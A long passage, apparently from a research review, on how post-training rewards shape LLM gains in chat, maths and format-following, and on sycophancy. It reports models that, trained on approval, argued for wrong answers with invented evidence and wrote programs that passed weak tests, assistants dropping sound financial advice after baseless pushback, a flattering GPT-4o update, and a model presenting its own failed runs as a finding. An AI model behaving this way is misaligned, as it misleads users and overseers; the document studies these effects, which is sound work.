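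Participants gave several kinds of reasons for their preferences. One liked the fine-tuned simulator's assistant because "bolded headlines" made a personal statement easier to follow. Another said that its text felt "more personal and natural" and reflected better on challenges and growth. A participant who wanted a slightly longer letter liked the length of the role-play-trained assistant's reply, while one who wanted a short blog post chose the initial assistant's more direct reply over a trained assistant's. Suh and colleagues selected these examples, so they do not show how common each reason was. Participants also followed a rubric when explaining their choices, which may have led them to mention some qualities more than others.

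Preferring a longer letter is not necessarily a bias. The participants had chosen their own topics and knew what they wanted to write, so length and headings were part of how well a reply served them. It would be a bias if they chose the longer reply and then found they had to cut it, or if a confident tone misled them. They took a median of 128 seconds to read both replies, choose one and write an explanation of at least 12 words, which is enough time to notice organisation and tone but leaves little for checking details.

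Participants valued the role-play-trained assistant's thoroughness and surface polish, yet chose it over the initial assistant only 50.6% of the time. Polish alone evidently did not make people prefer an assistant, so the other assistant's success probably also came from the personal and attentive qualities that participants described. Comparing only pairs of replies with similar length and formatting would show how much of the 58.1% remains.

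## What happens when the reward is changed

The three explanations lead to different predictions about training on a new reward. If gains follow the reward, training on correct answers should improve maths most and conversation least. If ability is the limit, maths should improve slowly whatever the reward. If the tests exaggerate the difference, it should shrink on maths problems that have an answer key. Bhaskar and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by training copies of one model on both kinds of reward and testing each copy on both kinds of task.

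### Two rewards and two kinds of task

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 6,000 answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained one copy on about 7,000 requests from WildChat, using a preference reward model to score its answers, and another on about 8,000 maths problems, rewarding each correct answer. They kept only maths problems that at least one version of the starting model solved in 20% to 80% of 16 attempts. Both copies were trained with GRPO for 120 steps, in groups of eight answers. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a version of the model trained to write out a plan, or "think", before answering.

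The maths test, MATH-500, has 500 hard problems with known answers. The AlpacaEval win rate is against a GPT-4 model and is corrected for length.

| Training | Maths (MATH-500) | Chat (AlpacaEval win rate) | Chat (WildBench, −100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no thinking | 13.0% | 26.8% | −10.6 |
| … then preference reward on chat requests | 18.8% | 46.7% | 33.2 |
| … then checked answers to maths problems | 21.5% | 25.3% | −7.4 |
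| Fine-tuned model, with thinking | 18.8% | 29.7% | −1.6 |
| … then preference reward on chat requests | 19.4% | 52.3% | 38.1 |
| … then checked answers to maths problems | 24.7% | 28.5% | −1.8 |

When the model answered without thinking, training with the preference reward raised its chat win rate by 20 points and its maths accuracy by about six. Training with a reward based on checked answers raised maths accuracy by 8.5 points and hardly changed either chat score. The larger gain moved from chat to maths, as expected if models improve most at what the reward measures.

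The reversal was uneven, however, with conversation gaining far more from its own reward than maths did from a perfect check. This could mean that maths is harder to teach, but a modest improvement in answers can also raise a win rate a lot.

The preference reward also improved maths nearly as much as the check did. With 500 problems, chance can easily produce a five-point gap between two models, so the difference between 18.8% and 21.5% means little. With thinking, the gap was 5.3 points, only just larger than chance would explain. The table therefore gives strong evidence that a maths reward does not improve chat, and weaker evidence that a preference reward does not improve maths.

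These copies had not reached a limit set by pretraining either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta built from the same pretrained model with millions of further examples, solves 45.2% of MATH-500, while the best copy in the table solves 24.7%. Training for longer, or starting from higher-quality worked solutions, might have closed much of that gap.

A more serious weakness is that the requests changed along with the reward. One copy was trained only on conversations and the other only on maths, so the differences in the table could come from either the requests or the reward. The choice of requests matters even when the reward stays the same. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept the preference reward but replaced the WildChat requests with a random mixture containing many maths problems and attempts to get round safety rules, the thinking model scored 22.2 on WildBench instead of 38.1.

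Another of their experiments changed only the reward. They trained the non-thinking model on the same WildChat requests with a different preference model, ArmoRM, which they describe as weaker. The trained model's WildBench score barely moved, from −10.6 to −10.2, whereas the original preference model had raised it to 33.2. Its creative writing score fell from 75.2 to 71.2. Training on real requests evidently does not improve conversation unless the preference model scores better answers higher. A model may be able to write in many styles, but that variety helps training only if the reward favours the good ones.

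### Preference training on a stronger assistant

The same researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the preference reward, again after fine-tuning it on Gemini's answers. This model was already an assistant, so its results show more clearly what the training added and took away.

| Test | Original assistant | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Preference training with thinking |
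|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (−100 to 100) | −7.0 | 12.1 | 42.0 | 50.4 |
| Creative writing | 55.0 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| PopQA (facts) | 36.4 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 34.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 70.0 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 23.8 | 23.5 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 75.6 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 57.1 |

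Preference training raised the fine-tuned model's maths accuracy by 21.8 points, a larger share of the scale than the 29.9-point gain on WildBench. But 16.4 of the 21.8 points only restored accuracy lost during fine-tuning, and the remaining 5.4 could be due to chance. Similarly, the MMLU-Redux score fell by 5.2 points during fine-tuning, then rose by 6.9 during preference training. The changes on PopQA and IFBench during preference training were too small to distinguish from no change.

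The contrast between kinds of task can therefore appear or disappear depending on the starting point. From the original assistant to the end of preference training, creative writing gained 28.6 points and maths 5.4, while factual recall lost 4.6. Much of that contrast came from the fine-tuning, which used no reward and trained the model to imitate 6,000 answers from a stronger one. This fine-tuning improved the model's writing but made it worse at maths.

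Preference training restored a lot of accuracy, which fits the idea that later training mostly changes how often a model gives answers it can already produce. The fine-tuned model had not lost the ability to solve those problems, since training with a reward that was not designed for maths brought its accuracy back within 120 steps. Bhaskar and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning adds new knowledge, and they attribute the limited maths results to their reward model, which had learned mainly from general chat. They also report that two earlier methods of preference training had sharply lowered maths scores, so recovery is not guaranteed. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles with fixed answers, the model's score fell from 10.3% to 8.8%.

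Thinking mainly improved chat, although it is best known for improving maths. The last column of the table shows a thinking version of the model, which was fine-tuned separately and scored 14.3 on WildBench and 40.6% on MATH-500 before preference training. After preference training, it scored eight points higher than the non-thinking version on WildBench and 13 points higher on AlpacaEval, but lower in maths. Across all the models, thinking added between 1.5 and 4 points to the average score, mostly through gains in chat.

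The content of the thoughts suggests why. After preference training, the model typically listed the user's constraints, grouped its ideas into themes and revised earlier parts of its plan. The thinking version of the base Llama model averaged only about 260 tokens of planning, while maths often needs thousands. Limiting its planning to fewer than 128 tokens cut its WildBench score from 38.1 to 23.5, so the planning evidently helped. The reward scored only the final answer, so models learned to use their thoughts for whatever raised that score, which in this training was a well-organised reply.

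Longer answers do not seem to fully explain the chat gains. Replies from the base Llama model grew by about 166 words during preference training, but its score on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, still rose by 20 points. In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench requests, people preferred the thinking version to the non-thinking one 62% of the time. This agrees with the automatic scores, though with so few requests the true figure could be close to 50%.

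### Rewarding only correct answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also trained only on rule-based rewards, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose by 62 points. Its responses mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, as one would expect if the reward did not account for readability.

Bhaskar's maths-trained copy started at a similar success rate to DeepSeek-AI's model, on easier problems, but gained only 8.5 points. Both runs rewarded correct answers, but DeepSeek-AI's model was far larger and trained for much longer. The kind of reward is a better predictor of which tasks will improve than of how much they will improve.

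OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares GPT-4o, the company's general assistant, with o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview solved 44.6% of problems in one attempt, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. Human trainers also compared anonymous answers from the two models to difficult, open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in maths, coding and data analysis, but not in some tasks involving ordinary language. Both models are now several generations old.

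The votes suggest that preference tests can detect better maths, because these people noticed the improvement without an answer key. They might have missed a gain of a few points. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because OpenAI does not say what it rewarded, and the two models differed in other ways, including how long they reasoned.

Other models trained on maths also do poorly in chat. Bhaskar and colleagues compared four of them with their own preference-trained models of similar size. The best of the four, OpenThinker2-7B, averaged 37.4 across three chat tests and a creative writing test, and the others averaged between 8.2 and 25.5. The preference-trained models averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. But three of the four maths models had learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so their poor chat scores are weak evidence about rewards.

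The fourth model, SimpleRL-Zoo, is the untuned Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths by reinforcement learning. The untuned model scored −65.8 on WildBench and 39.1 in creative writing, and SimpleRL-Zoo scored 4.9 and 53.2. Bhaskar's team also trained the untuned model on the preference reward, without thinking, and it scored 13.4 and 50.7. Maths training therefore produced most of the improvement that preference training did on WildBench, and a slightly larger improvement in creative writing.

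This seems to contradict their direct comparison, in which maths training barely changed chat performance. The difference is probably due to the starting models. An untuned model often fails to answer, or answers and then runs on into unrelated text, and training with a maths reward can teach it to answer a question and stop. The models in the direct comparison had already learned to do this from Gemini's answers. The two teams also used different prompts and training data, so the closeness of the scores may be partly a coincidence.

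### A reward that includes success at the task

Suh and colleagues took their rubric from CollabLLM, a project whose own reward included whether the conversation had accomplished its task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in conversations with a simulated user who wanted help with a maths problem, a program or a document. The reward for a whole conversation was

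R = task success − min( λ · tokens, 1 ) + interactivity

In maths, task success depends on whether the final answer matches the known one, and in programming on whether the code passes its tests. For documents, task success is the BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording of the finished text overlaps with the published article used as the simulated user's goal. The middle term penalises long conversations, with λ set at 0.0005 for maths and code and 0.0001 for documents. An LLM judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

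Suppose two maths conversations each run to 1,000 tokens, which lowers each one's reward by 0.5. One reaches the right answer and gets an interactivity rating of 0.5, for a total of 1.0. The other reaches a wrong answer but gets a perfect interactivity rating of 1, for a total of 0.5. A correct answer adds as much reward as going from the lowest interactivity rating to the highest, so the judge's rating can't easily outweigh it.

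A single reply may not finish the task, so Wu and colleagues scored each reply by what it led to. They let the conversation continue for up to two more turns, did this three times, and averaged the scores. An assistant that asked a good question could earn credit for the better answer that followed.

The table compares their most interactive version with the best untrained baseline, the same Llama model with instructions to ask questions and take initiative.

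| Task | Baseline | After training | Gain in points | Relative gain | Relative gain in interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (correct answers) | 12.5% | 16.5% | 4.0 | 32.0% | 30% |
| Code (tests passed) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 2.0 | 18.2% | 54% |
| Documents (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 5.1% | 48% |

By either measure, task success improved most in maths and least in document editing, the opposite of what Suh and colleagues found. The relative gains exaggerate the improvement because the baseline solved so few problems. With 200 maths problems, the rise from 12.5% to 16.5% is eight more correct answers, which could be chance. Points of BLEU and points of accuracy are also not comparable, since an excellent article may share few phrases with the one the user had in mind.

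Interactivity rose by 30 points out of 100 for documents, 18 for code and 14 for maths, far more than task success did. Its relative gain was also larger than that of task success for documents and code, and about equal for maths. Wu and colleagues report a 36.4% gain in interactivity for maths, but they measure it from the model without special instructions. An assistant can quickly raise its interactivity rating by asking more questions, but it can't get better at algebra that way.

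The reward also separated replies more widely in maths than in document editing, with standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.10 among the preferred replies the researchers generated for training. Much of that difference presumably arises because a maths answer is either right or wrong, while two reasonable drafts tend to get similar BLEU scores.

The assistant may have become better at finding out what the problem was, rather than at solving it. The simulated user starts vaguely and adds details later, so an assistant can fail a maths or coding task because it never learned the full request. In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed that it should also convert everything to lower case and remove common words, and its final program failed. The trained model accommodated the user by asking about such choices first, and as a result its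 program passed every test.

This weakens the third step of Suh and colleagues' argument, which is that success at a task with a correct answer depends largely on problem-solving ability. That is fair for an exam question but less so for a half-explained request for code. Giving both assistants the complete problem in a single message would show whether any of the gain came from better problem solving.

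The habit of asking also carried over to other work. Wu and colleagues took the assistant trained only on coding tasks, which can be checked mechanically, and gave it questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. The change was not entirely an improvement, because the trained assistant answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, while the original model answered 90.4%.

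### Preference training that also improved reasoning

Training on a preference reward can also affect scores on tasks with correct answers. NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a family of open reasoning models, including a 49-billion-parameter version trained on a preference reward in two rounds of 500 steps. That model's score on Arena Hard, a test of which answers people are likely to prefer, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. Its scores also rose on every other benchmark NVIDIA used except IFEval. Those benchmarks covered competition maths, programming, graduate-level science and the use of software tools.

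Neither the requests nor the reward model was specialised for maths, code or science. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that the training helped the model make better use of what it already knew. They do not give the size of each gain, and some may have been small. Still, if six benchmarks were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently, all six would rise only once in 64 times.

Two differences from the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained could account for this. NVIDIA's model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and could solve 63.3% of the 2024 AIME, so correct reasoning was common in its answers. Its reward model had 70 billion parameters and may have scored correct solutions above incorrect ones more reliably than the smaller judges did. Either difference would increase the effect of training on correctness. Training the same model with a weaker reward model would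 help separate the two explanations.

The result shows that preference rewards can improve more than conversation. Whether they also improve maths seems to depend on the model and the scorer. IFEval, the one exception, is a stranger case because its tasks need very little reasoning.

### Why format rules resist preference training

IFEval contains 541 simple requests with rules that a program can check, such as not using any commas. IFBench has 294 harder ones, with rules such as including three numbers in the 22nd sentence. Following these rules is one of the plainest ways to accommodate a user, so training that rewards accommodation should improve scores on both benchmarks.

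Training has usually not improved instruction following. Suh and colleagues found no significant improvement in length and format. Bhaskar and colleagues used GRPO with the preference reward to train eight fine-tuned models, and IFEval scores fell for seven of them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without thinking dropped from 70.8% to 61.2%, a loss too large to attribute to chance.

The reward is the remaining explanation for the drop, since neither lack of ability nor grading errors can account for it. The model already followed the rules about 70% of the time, so training had plenty of correct answers to reinforce, and a program does the grading. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that a preference model does not reliably detect whether an answer follows a rule like the one about commas, which makes its scores an unreliable training signal.

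This alone would predict no change, but the scores fell, so answers that broke the rules must have earned higher rewards on average than answers that followed them. That is plausible because many rules restrict things that preference models favour. A reply of 80 words will often seem less helpful than one of 250, even if the user asked for fewer than 100, and prose without commas tends to sound stilted. In the runs on the base Llama model, answers grew longer, and in those without thinking they also gained about seven bullet points each. These changes would have made the answers worse for a user who had asked for one short paragraph.

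The results for different algorithms support this account. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the non-thinking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and with PPO, an older method related to GRPO. DPO raised the model's WildBench score to 27.9 and left its IFEval score at 71.2%. PPO and GRPO raised WildBench above 40 but lowered IFEval to about 62%. Compliance fell only when training pushed the model further towards high-scoring answers. The non-thinking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the exception among the eight models, improving on both tests.

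If the reward causes the problem, a better reward should fix it, and one did in *Llama-Nemotron*. NVIDIA wrote requests containing between one and ten detailed instructions and rewarded the model when a program found that it had followed them. Fewer than 120 steps of this training improved scores on tests of both instruction following and reasoning. The 49-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval rose from 81.9% after fine-tuning to 89.2% by the end of training. NVIDIA modelled its checker on the one in IFEval, so some of the gain may be specific to that kind of test.

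NVIDIA found that training for IFEval could lower the Arena Hard score, and vice versa. For its 49-billion-parameter model, it combined the parameters of different versions and chose a compromise between the two scores.

Preference training can improve instruction following if the comparisons reward it. NVIDIA ran two rounds of preference training on its smallest model and aimed the second at instruction following. The model's IFEval score rose from 69.9% to 79.3% with reasoning on and to 82.1% with it off. The obstacle to improving instruction following is therefore what the comparisons reward, not the use of comparisons itself.

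In these studies, the results for format rules are much like those for correct answers, even though format rules belong to ordinary writing requests. This is stronger evidence for the reward explanation than the maths results are, because in maths a weak scorer and a weak solver usually occur together. With format rules, the model can do the task and only the scoring is poor.

### Evidence from released models

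Companies rarely publish the rewards used to train their leading models, so past releases can show which abilities improved together but not why. They do show that writing does not always improve first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drew complaints that its prose was unwieldy and harder to read than the earlier GPT-4.5's. Asked about this at a public meeting in January 2026, chief executive Sam Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that focusing on one thing sometimes meant neglecting another.

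Altman's explanation concerns a company's limited time more than any property of the tasks. Developers decide which rewards to build, which requests to collect and which scores to watch, so an ability can fall behind because nobody worked on it. Users' complaints about one release are not a controlled test of other explanations. Altman also predicted that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5, which suggests he did not think better reasoning had to make writing worse.

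Tasks with correct answers do not all improve together, either. Lee reports scores from the research group Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the maths index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Tests can check much of the work in both fields, so whether work can be checked does not determine how good a model becomes at it.

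Open-ended work has improved as well. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the models contributed to the rise.

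Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that required judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

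Coding and data analysis can also involve judgment, and the models made mistakes there too. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A program that only checked whether the code ran would have missed the error.

These results compare levels of performance, while Suh and colleagues' finding is about improvement during one stage of training. A model can improve more in writing than in maths during that stage and still be better at maths. But the results show that the best assistants of late 2026 are not generally strongest at open-ended work.

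Epoch repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks. Hong and colleagues had pointed out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so a model can lead on them and still have undetected weaknesses in other work.

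## Whether pleasing users is the same as helping them

In writing, teaching and advice, fitting an answer to the person is part of doing the task well. A personal statement has to sound like the applicant, and a student who wants to work through a problem needs a hint rather than a solution. But a user can also be wrong about a fact or want approval for a bad decision, and an assistant that agrees will please the user without helping. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. A reward for accommodating users may teach an assistant to adapt helpfully or to be sycophantic, depending on whether the judge can tell the two apart.

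### The same task with different users

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores success at a task separately from the user's satisfaction. It contains 806 tasks in health consultation, coding, maths tutoring, financial advice, customer service and travel planning, and different simulated users bring the same task to an assistant. Each user follows a card that describes a personality and its needs, such as a programmer who learns best from examples. The assistant never sees the card and has to infer the needs from the conversation. A neutral user without a card provides a comparison. Outside maths, every version of a task starts with the same question and the same first reply, so the conversations diverge only after that.

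The task score depends on the domain. Programs test the code, and graders check maths solutions for a correct result and valid reasoning. In health, the score is the share of listed relevant enquiries that the assistant covered. Finance uses an expert rubric, and customer service checks whether the assistant completed the case according to company policy. For the needs score, a judge considers only needs that the user expressed and the assistant had a chance to meet. A satisfied need earns 1, a partly satisfied one 0.5 and an unmet one 0. The table gives averages out of 100, with ranks in brackets. The task average leaves out travel, where the original score requires the assistant to record a choice even if the user would rather wait.

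| Assistant | Task success | Expressed needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.5 (1) | 86.7 (5) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.6 (2) | 84.7 (8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.7 (3) | 91.3 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.2 (4) | 81.9 (13) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8 (5) | 88.1 (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 (6) | 86.6 (6) |
| Grok 4.6 | 74.5 (7) | 83.1 (11) |
| Gemini 3.8 | 72.7 (8) | 80.9 (15) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.6 (9) | 85.3 (7) |
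| Kimi K3 | 72.0 (10) | 84.2 (9) |
| Gemini 3.7 | 71.9 (11) | 79.4 (16) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 70.8 (12) | 83.3 (10) |
| Qwen 3.8 | 70.5 (13) | 78.9 (18) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 69.7 (14) | 79.3 (17) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.6 (15) | 89.1 (2) |
| GLM 5.3 | 68.9 (16) | 81.4 (14) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 66.2 (17) | 83.1 (12) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.3 (18) | 86.8 (4) |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 56.1 (19) | 71.6 (20) |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.2 (20) | 72.7 (19) |

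The correlation between the models' ranks for tasks and for needs is 0.50, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without the two models at the bottom of both lists, it falls to 0.31. GPT-6 Luna ranks 18th for tasks but fourth for needs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks fourth for tasks and 13th for needs. A model can still be good at both, as GPT-6 Astra is.

The two scores agree much more in some domains than in others:

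| Domain | Task scores | Needs scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80.7 to 98.7 | 58.0 to 91.3 | 0.68 |
| Customer service | 22.7 to 94.2 | 46.7 to 79.4 | 0.55 |
| Coding | 62.4 to 97.3 | 83.3 to 96.5 | 0.54 |
| Finance | 35.4 to 64.6 | 55.4 to 90.1 | 0.18 |
| Health | 39.7 to 62.3 | 77.4 to 99.7 | −0.05 |
| Travel | – | 83.0 to 94.0 | – |

With 20 models, the correlations for finance and health are too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 98.5 for patients' needs but only 41.0 for the consultation itself. In one case, it gave two patients everything they asked for, but it covered 69% of the relevant enquiries with the patient who volunteered a lot of information and 27% with the one who wanted to focus on next steps. Patients can't ask an assistant to enquire about a symptom if they don't know it matters.

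Users can also get a correct result without the help they wanted. Deng and colleagues examined 4,594 coding conversations that ended with a working program and had a needs score, and 43.8% left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. Maths tutors satisfied students who wanted a demonstration better than students who wanted a hint first (86.6 against 75.3), and the gap was about as large when every conversation reached the right answer. A tutor can give away the solution without lowering its task score, even if the student wanted to do that part of the work.

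In finance, the two scores sometimes diverged. GPT-6 Astra recommended a put option, a contract that protects against a fall in price, then withdrew the recommendation when a simulated client challenged it without offering new facts. Astra's task score fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it received full credit for meeting all three of the client's expressed needs. Across the models, 17 answers to this question began with the best option under the expert rubric, and 16 of those dropped it after the challenge. Deng and colleagues caution that an alternative recommendation isn't necessarily wrong, but the assistants changed their advice because of an objection that contained no evidence.

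GPT-6 Luna did most of the model-based grading, and OpenAI's models took the first four places for meeting users' needs, so the grading may have been biased towards models from the same company. Any such bias didn't extend to every score, since GPT-6 Sol and Luna itself came last on the health task score. The users were simulated, and a response that meets a need on the rubric may not satisfy a real person. The benchmark tests finished models, so it can't show what effect any particular reward had during training.

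### Training on approval when the answer is known

An older experiment did change the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven-billion-parameter models on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers but the reward only approximated people's approval. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One reward came from a preference model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another from a model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments.

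The other task was programming. The researchers had noticed that people checking a program usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they automatically rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A fully correct program had to pass all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The last column of the table covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

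| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, model of people's verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

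The results for questions about stories now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the reward model never received the story, and the model being trained received only the beginning. In 86% to 88% of cases, the beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could score the argument only on how plausible it sounded.

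Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Training with a general preference model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. When the full story was available, rewarding the model for pleasing people taught it to answer correctly.

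Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming result still stands, but it is in some doubt because the training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but object that this experiment gives little evidence of how strong the incentive is when the judge and the model have the information they need.

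### From annotators' bias to agreement

Even a well-informed reward model can favour agreement if the people who compared the answers did. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it (a) and those that correct it (c). If a preference model fits the comparisons exactly, then for each pair

log [ P(a preferred to c) / P(c preferred to a) ] = r(a) − r(c)

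Averaging both sides over all such pairs gives

average log-odds of preferring agreement = average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting

The right-hand side is the reward gap for agreement. If the annotators' bias makes this gap positive, the covariance result described earlier implies that light training will make the assistant agree with false beliefs more often.

Counting wins is not enough to measure this bias, because log-odds give extra weight to strong preferences. A few strongly preferred corrections can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

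Annotators may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own messages, since someone who states a false belief probably holds it. If they are right, feedback from an assistant's users would be riskier than comparisons by independent annotators, even though users know much more about what they wanted.

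Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty when an answer endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

A is 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for any other. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

λ = b · log( M_agree / M_correct )

or zero if that is negative. As before, b is the strength of the KL penalty. M_agree is the average of exp(r/b) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its correcting answers. Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by M_correct/M_agree. Both groups then have the same average weight, so the share of agreeing answers stays where it started.

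For example, if 30% of a model's answers agree with a false belief and score one point more than the rest, but all the answers are otherwise alike, ordinary training with b = 0.5 would raise agreement to 76%. A one-point penalty keeps it at 30%. Training can still favour the clearer and more useful answers among those that agree and among those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy that meets the constraint is closer, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary training.

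The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false, because penalizing agreement with a true belief would discourage correct answers. An answer key can show that a user has a date wrong, but there may be nothing to check a user's account of a quarrel with a friend against. Agreement is also hard to detect when an answer merely accepts the user's framing, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

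Shapira and colleagues have tested the earlier steps of the argument but have not trained a model with the penalty. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, drawing more answers made agreement with the user more likely on these prompts and correction more likely on the others.

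### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

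The update had added, among other changes, a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, and it initially believed that the changes together had weakened the main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

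Arithmetic shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, and user feedback scores it two points below. In a weighted average, the correction scores higher if feedback has less than a third of the weight, but the flattering answer scores higher if feedback has more, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published the weights or tested the thumbs signal separately, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Based on OpenAI's account, user feedback is a likely contributor but not the proven cause.

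OpenAI's tests before release would not have distinguished pleasing users from helping them. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

### Training for warmth

Developers also train assistants to sound friendly, which can affect more than the tone of their answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took real conversations, rewrote the assistant's replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned the models on the results.

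The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions about facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and by 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. They did about as well as before on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, so a developer who tested only maths would have missed the rise in errors.

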